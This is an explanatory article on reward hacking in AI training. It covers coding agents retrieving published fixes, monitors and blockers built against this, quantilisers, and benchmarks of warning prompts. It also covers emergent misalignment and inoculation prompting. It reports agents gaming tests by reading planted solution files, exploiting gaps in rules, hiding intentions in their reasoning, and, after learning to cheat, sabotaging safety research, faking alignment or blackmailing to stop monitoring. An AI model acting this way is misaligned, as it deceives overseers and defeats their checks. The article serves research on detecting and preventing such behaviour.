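| The instructions | Forbid shortcuts | Adversarial |
| The training | Tell the model during training that it may cheat | None directly, but it limits the spread of other misbehaviour |

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the variants tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, a fresh test may be enough for someone choosing among a few models, but a developer training a capable agent needs remedies for all four.

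### Adding measures and closing loopholes

Retesting the winner with the same measure removes luck from its reported score but leaves any flaw in the measure. Adding a second measure helps only where its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose two graders each wrongly approve 1 percent of bad solutions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.01 percent of bad solutions get past both. If they share half their mistakes, at least 0.5 percent do. Training an agent on both graders rewards it for finding the bad solutions that both approve, so it helps to keep one grader out of training.

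Designers can sometimes rule out a loophole in advance. For example, potential-based shaping prevents an agent from accumulating bonuses by going in circles. More often, designers discover a loophole by watching agents exploit it.

Developers often train coding agents on real bugs from GitHub. The agent gets a copy of the project from before the bug was fixed and earns a reward if its own fix passes the tests. But the copy may include the project's later history, which contains the published fix.

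The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, plots performance on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, during training with and without a program that blocks attempts to get the published fixes. The team had already removed later changes and links to the online project from the agents' copies of the code. Without the blocker, agents still found the fixes as they became more capable, by reconnecting their copies to GitHub or downloading the history again. Their scores in that run therefore reflect both how well they fix bugs and how well they find published fixes.

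The blocker rejects any command that contains both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and tells the agent what it may not do. The team kept internet access on because agents also need it to install software and read documentation. During training with the blocker, the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns.

The team reviewed runs manually and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the cheating. But such a simple rule would not catch an agent that installed a newer release of the software with the bug already fixed.

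Other developers have found similar leaks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that increasingly searched the project history during training, until the developers switched to copies of the project without the later changes. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents also copied working code from build folders and a second source directory. The developers removed these copies and restored the original test files before scoring, so that agents could not pass by editing the tests.

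### Why one reward may not be enough for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), also by the Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as coding agents improve. A good check has to be cheap enough for training, reflect what people want and resist exploitation, and the usual checks each fall short somewhere:

- Unit tests, which run the code and check its output, are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what people want.
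- Language-model judges can assess more of it cheaply, but stronger agents learn to exploit them.
- Human experts are reliable but too slow to judge millions of runs.

In web design, when a judge saw only the source code and screenshots, agents learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. The countermeasure was a judge that clicks buttons and fills in forms in a live browser. Agents trained with it got higher test scores, and the length of their code stayed stable.

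For bug fixing, the team kept the unit tests and added a monitor that examines each run's commands, network access and edits. If a run matches a known pattern of cheating, such as opening the published fix, training reduces its reward. A language model also reviews new runs for shortcuts missing from the list of known patterns, and the team adds those that recur.

The team had already removed the most obvious leaks, and most of the remaining suspicious behaviours were not associated with a higher pass rate. However, the 4.3 percent of runs that retrieved a solution passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall.

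The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A "clean" pass is one that did not trigger it.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Flagged passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% |

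The average total pass rate fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The same monitor supplied the penalties and decided which passes were clean, so the measured improvement includes any passes that used shortcuts it missed. An independent audit would give better evidence, though even the best monitor on HackBench was far from perfect at locating shortcuts. The Qwen monitor penalises agents for their actions. Rogero notes that penalising their visible reasoning instead can make that reasoning less informative, because models may learn to hide their intentions while still cheating.

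These experiments support the claim that coding agents need several kinds of check, and that developers have to keep updating the checks. *The Verification Horizon* also calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained optimisation, citing Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem doesn't show that training will find a way to exploit the reward. For a few problems, such as finding large cap sets, a fixed program can check exactly what people want.

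### Quantilisers

Stopping training early and limiting how far a policy can move from its starting point both reduce the pressure on a flawed measure. A *quantiliser* reduces that pressure for individual choices. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches zero it behaves more and more like an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

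Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Let c(a) be the harm that the action does but the proxy ignores, where c(a) is never negative. The actions that the quantiliser keeps have a total probability of q under D, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get a probability of zero. For every action, therefore, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

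expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

A quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of choosing from the whole distribution. If choosing from the whole distribution causes a disaster with probability 0.001 and q = 0.01, the quantiliser causes one with probability at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. For example, if 100 of 100,000 equally likely actions are disastrous, the worst case is that all 100 are among the 1,000 best-scoring ones. An agent that always took the top-scoring action could then cause a disaster every time.

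A smaller q gives a higher proxy score but a weaker guarantee. The table assumes that proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, that an action's true value is its score minus the hidden harm, and that the average hidden harm in the trusted distribution is 0.01.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average harm | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
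| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Of these values, q = 0.03 gives the best guarantee. Choosing q well requires an estimate of the hidden harm, which the proxy leaves out. The caution also lowers performance when the proxy is accurate. In that case, q = 0.03 averages 2.27, while taking the best of 10,000 sampled actions would average 3.85.

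*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilization's guarantee holds. The guarantee depends on a limit to how much hidden good an action can do. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average effect is zero, so the distribution looks harmless, but the half with the highest proxy scores could consist entirely of harmful actions. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the trusted actions has a guarantee.

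Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes three choices in a row, a particular sequence can be up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained on this reward leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, Carey counted keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers as cheating. The trusted distributions were recordings of people playing, and the quantilisers learned to imitate the top-scoring ones.

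In all three tasks, the quantilisers did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximise the proxy. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser clearly outperformed plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and in a task with a car on a hill. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball.

Finding a distribution to trust is also difficult. *When to use quantilization* argues that people who write a reward function may forget a possible failure, but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is less plausible if the distribution comes from a language model. In METR's prompt trial, o3 took shortcuts in at least 70 percent of runs under every wording, so a random choice from its own solutions would usually be a shortcut.

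*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that optimising less will be worthwhile, because it weakens all of an agent's planning, including the useful part. It argues that limiting how many later steps count towards an action's reward is more promising. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training may reward it for writing easy tests, because the program can then pass them more easily. This incentive disappears if an overseer instead approves or rejects the tests when the agent writes them and later success doesn't affect that reward, but the overseer still has to recognise poor tests.

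Another option is to penalise only unusual outputs. In best-of-n selection, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score, and the penalty grows as an answer becomes less typical. In Gans's three-output example, the rare answer C had a proxy reward of 0.64 and the better answer A had 0.62. A penalty of 0.05 on C would lower it to 0.59, so best-of-n would select A however many answers the model generated. But the penalty would also count against good answers that are unusual, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

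### Telling agents not to cheat

An instruction takes very little effort to add, but a designer can only forbid a loophole after finding it. Amit Roth, Ivan Bercovich and Yonathan Efroni tested how much this limitation matters in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, which planted the same loophole in 89 coding tasks. Each task had an extra folder, called admin, that contained the reference solution and the tests. Software recorded whenever an agent accessed these files.

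Five agents attempted every task with no warning and with four warnings that revealed progressively more. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

| Model | No warning | "Hacking vulnerability" | "Information leak" | No solution or test files | Don't read admin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
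| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column is the most realistic for an unknown loophole, because the prompt warns only that there may be an unintended way to solve the task. Excluding Gemini, this warning cut the average rate from 33 to 18 percent. Mentioning an information leak, even without saying where it was, cut the rate to 4 percent. Warnings therefore work much better when designers already know what kind of loophole to expect, but in that case they can often close it instead.

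Gemini's rise from 47.7 to 59.8 percent could be chance, but the general warning clearly did not work on it as it did on the other models. In one run, Gemini's reasoning classified using the solution file as valid problem-solving rather than an exploit. According to GLM-5.2's reasoning, the strictest rule had a gap because it prohibited reading the files in the admin folder but not running them.

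These rates can understate cheating because the software monitors only the planted files. An agent that exploits a different weakness in the tests, or finds the solution online, counts as honest. The rates can also overstate cheating because the software flags every access, even if the agent doesn't use the file. The rates without a warning need careful reading because the note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid agents to open them. In one of these runs, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it.

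A low cheating rate on the planted files is only weak evidence about other kinds of shortcut. The researchers also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where they cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, and on EvilGenie, where they cheated on at most 2 percent. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

### When training rewards cheating

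If a developer misses a loophole during training, the model can learn other bad behavior besides exploiting it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing rewarded sycophancy.

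*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on human feedback removed the Anthropic models' misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

*Inoculation prompting* worked better. The developer adds an instruction during training that says cheating is acceptable, then removes it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues think models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad intentions, so rewarding cheating strengthens other bad behaviour too. An instruction that permits the cheating weakens this association. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced the other bad behaviour by 75 to 90 percent and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

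Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test runs. They then checked whether the model would misbehave in other ways, such as using blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat. But when the training prompt said that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case", misbehaviour stayed close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

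Inoculation did not stop the model from cheating during training. Researchers hope the model will cheat only when it has permission, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Two small Qwen models cheated in nearly every training attempt but almost never after the added instruction was removed.

Permission to cheat may work only if it is present while the model is being rewarded for cheating. Jose and Stastny also trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, before any reward for cheating. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged, but it was still misaligned after it learned to cheat. Its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

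The evidence for inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit in the models tested.

Dubiński and colleagues raise a different doubt, that inoculation may hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction to do so. When the same instruction appeared in later tests, 11.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or extreme. The figure was 21.6 percent when the training answers came from another model. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

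An instruction that means the opposite of the training instruction can also bring the behaviour back. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography while instructing it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, the trained models almost never called themselves Hitler, but some did when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

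Both experiments used fixed training examples rather than reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues think that inoculation may work better for reward hacking than for behaviour that models associate more strongly with bad intentions. Even so, a developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could miss the remaining misbehaviour, and someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess which words would reveal it.
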